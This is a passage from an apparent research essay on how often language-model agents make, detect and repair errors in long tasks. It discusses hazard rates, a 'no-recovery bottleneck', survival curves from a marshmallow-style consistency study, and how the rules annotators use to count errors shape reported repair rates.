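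The experiments used two small models and one arithmetic task, so they don't show that the assumption fails for METR's tasks. But a software task that takes a person eight hours may well come with longer instructions and more files than one that takes an hour, which could make the first hour of the longer task harder.

The experiments do give some support for splitting long tasks into shorter ones. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task, it failed on 1.4% to 4.6% of each block of six steps, about as often as in the 24-step task. But in practice, someone would have to know that the intermediate value was correct.

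### How general is the no-recovery bottleneck?

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) draws together 27 papers on the failures of language-model agents. (This is Rui Zhao, not the Zhao of the arithmetic experiments.) It describes a "no-recovery bottleneck", in which an agent that goes wrong deep inside a long task has little ability to detect the error and go back. The paper suggests that this may be one reason the chance of staying free of errors falls faster than it would under a constant hazard.

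An inability to recover doesn't explain such a fall, because Agent F never repairs anything and its hazard is constant. The chance of making no errors depends only on the error rate, so it falls faster only if that rate rises, as it did in Sinha and colleagues' experiment. If the measure is finishing the task instead of avoiding errors, a repair rate that worsens over time would also cause a faster fall. If E repaired 80% of its errors instead of 90% late in a task, its hazard would double there. The zero recovery rate at long distances in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* makes such a decline in repair plausible, but Albayaydh and colleagues don't measure it.

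The term comes from *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026), where it has a narrower meaning. Pushkin and Abbé asked models to solve puzzles by making each move in a separate call, with only the current position as input. This stops a long history from confusing the model, but the model also can't look back and correct a wrong move. The bottleneck is a limit of this extreme way of dividing up a task, not of language-model agents in general.

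Their results also show why an average error rate can mislead. In Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, o4-mini's errors were rare at every step. In Checkers Jumping, which involves swapping two rows of pieces, most steps were almost error-free, but a few had error rates above 50%. Different models had trouble with different steps.

If a puzzle has 195 steps, and one has a 60% error rate while the rest are perfect, the average error rate is 0.3%. If three calls vote on each move and wrong answers agree, the chance of solving the puzzle falls from 40% to 35%, because the majority is usually wrong at the hard step. If the same errors were spread evenly across the steps, voting would raise the chance from 55% to 99%. Both cases have the same average error count, but the survival curve for time to first error drops sharply at one step only in the first case.

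Pushkin and Abbé reduced the problem by having the model work out several moves ahead before committing to one. This raised o4-mini's success rate from 0% to 76% on a version of Checkers Jumping that takes 195 moves. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) similarly reports that agents that chose one step at a time rarely succeeded after an early error, while agents that looked ahead and evaluated whole sequences recovered wherever the first error occurred. A repair rate therefore depends on both the model and the program that runs it.

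Duan and colleagues' agents repaired about half of their errors on ordinary computer tasks, so this evidence doesn't support a general inability to recover either. Recovery also seems to be improving. On tasks where all three OSWorld models made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64% of its errors, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 44%. Albayaydh and colleagues themselves report METR's view that greater reliability and better error recovery explain much of the growth in time horizons.

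### Conversations that stop at the first failure

Survival analyses of conversations usually reveal little about recovery, because they stop at the first failure. In Li and colleagues' study of chat models under pressure, a model that gives in at the third message and corrects itself at the fourth has the same survival time as one that gives in at the third and never does.

They compared several ways of modelling the risk. A Cox model assumes that a factor, such as a more forceful message, multiplies the hazard by the same amount at every turn. An accelerated failure time model assumes that the factor lengthens or shortens the time until failure. A random survival forest combines many decision trees and needs neither assumption. The choice matters if some kinds of pressure work immediately and others only after several turns.

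*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* adapts the Stanford marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and receive two. At each of 20 steps, the agent chose between waiting and claiming its reward. Claiming earned one point and ended the episode, while waiting until the end earned two. The eight models tested, which included GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, are all small or old by current standards. They played 84,540 episodes in total.

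About 6% of agents claimed the reward at the first step, and 18% had done so by the end. The hazard therefore fell to an average of about 0.7% at each later step. But the Kaplan–Meier curves for individual models had different shapes. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low, nearly constant hazard. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 made most of their claims early, while Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had a second period of risk near the end. The pooled curve fits none of these groups well.

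Telling a model to play a child multiplied the odds of a claim at each step by 8.7 compared with playing an adult, and telling it to play an elderly person multiplied them by 5.6. Seeing what other agents chose had no measurable effect on the odds. Requiring the agent to question itself before deciding raised them by 10%. Among agents that claimed early, those whose explanations contained more words such as "because" and "however" contradicted themselves slightly more often, but the correlation (0.04) was too weak to be of practical use.

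An agent that eats the marshmallow early may not have failed. The rules allowed agents to eat it at any time, and a model playing a child who craves marshmallows may be following its instructions when it does. The survival curves accurately show when agents stop waiting, but calling this a loss of consistency assumes, as the researchers do, that the agents should have waited.

### Who decides what counts as an error?

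A program can check every step in Sinha and colleagues' sums and Zhao's chains, but few real tasks allow this. Opening a file that turns out to be irrelevant may be a mistake or a sensible way to learn how a project works. Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in failed attempts at more realistic tasks, and estimated that between 20% and 48% of failures resembled it, depending on the benchmark. They relied on written descriptions of what went wrong, and acknowledge that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective.

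Duan and colleagues define an error as an incorrect state that may lead to failure, and they include repeated actions that stall progress. Two language models marked the errors independently, and three researchers then checked every one. The researchers could see the models' labels, which may have influenced them. Several failed attempts to fix the same problem count as one error, but a problem that returns after a repair counts as a new one. If each failed attempt counted separately, an agent that clicked the wrong button three times before finding the right one would have made three errors instead of one.

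The rules for counting errors can change the results a great deal. Suppose an annotator finds 20 errors in an agent's work. The agent repaired ten of them, and each of the other ten caused a task to fail. A stricter annotator also marks 60 small slips that the agent corrected at the next step. The repair rate rises from 50% to 88%, and the number of errors survived per fatal error rises from one to seven, although the agent did the same things and failed the same ten tasks. Comparing agents on errors survived makes sense only if the same people applied the same rules to all of them.

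Repairs also have to be defined. Suppose an agent emails a contract to the wrong client and then sends it to the right one. Both clients now have the contract. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes benchmarks that use different tests for recovery. ReTrace accepts a recovery if the agent's later actions lead to the same outcomes as they would have from the intended state. UndoBench and LIMBO check a record of lasting effects, which would still contain the misdirected email.

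To rely less on annotators, evaluators could save the state of the task before and after a suspicious step, restart the agent many times from each state, and compare how often it finishes. The size of the drop in completion rate would measure how bad the step was. But reliably detecting a drop of six percentage points takes roughly 1,000 restarts from each state, and the method works only where the evaluator can restore the whole environment.

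The answer would also depend on which agent continued from the saved state. With 50 steps left, E and F each have a 61% chance of finishing. An error lowers E's chance to 54% and F's to zero.
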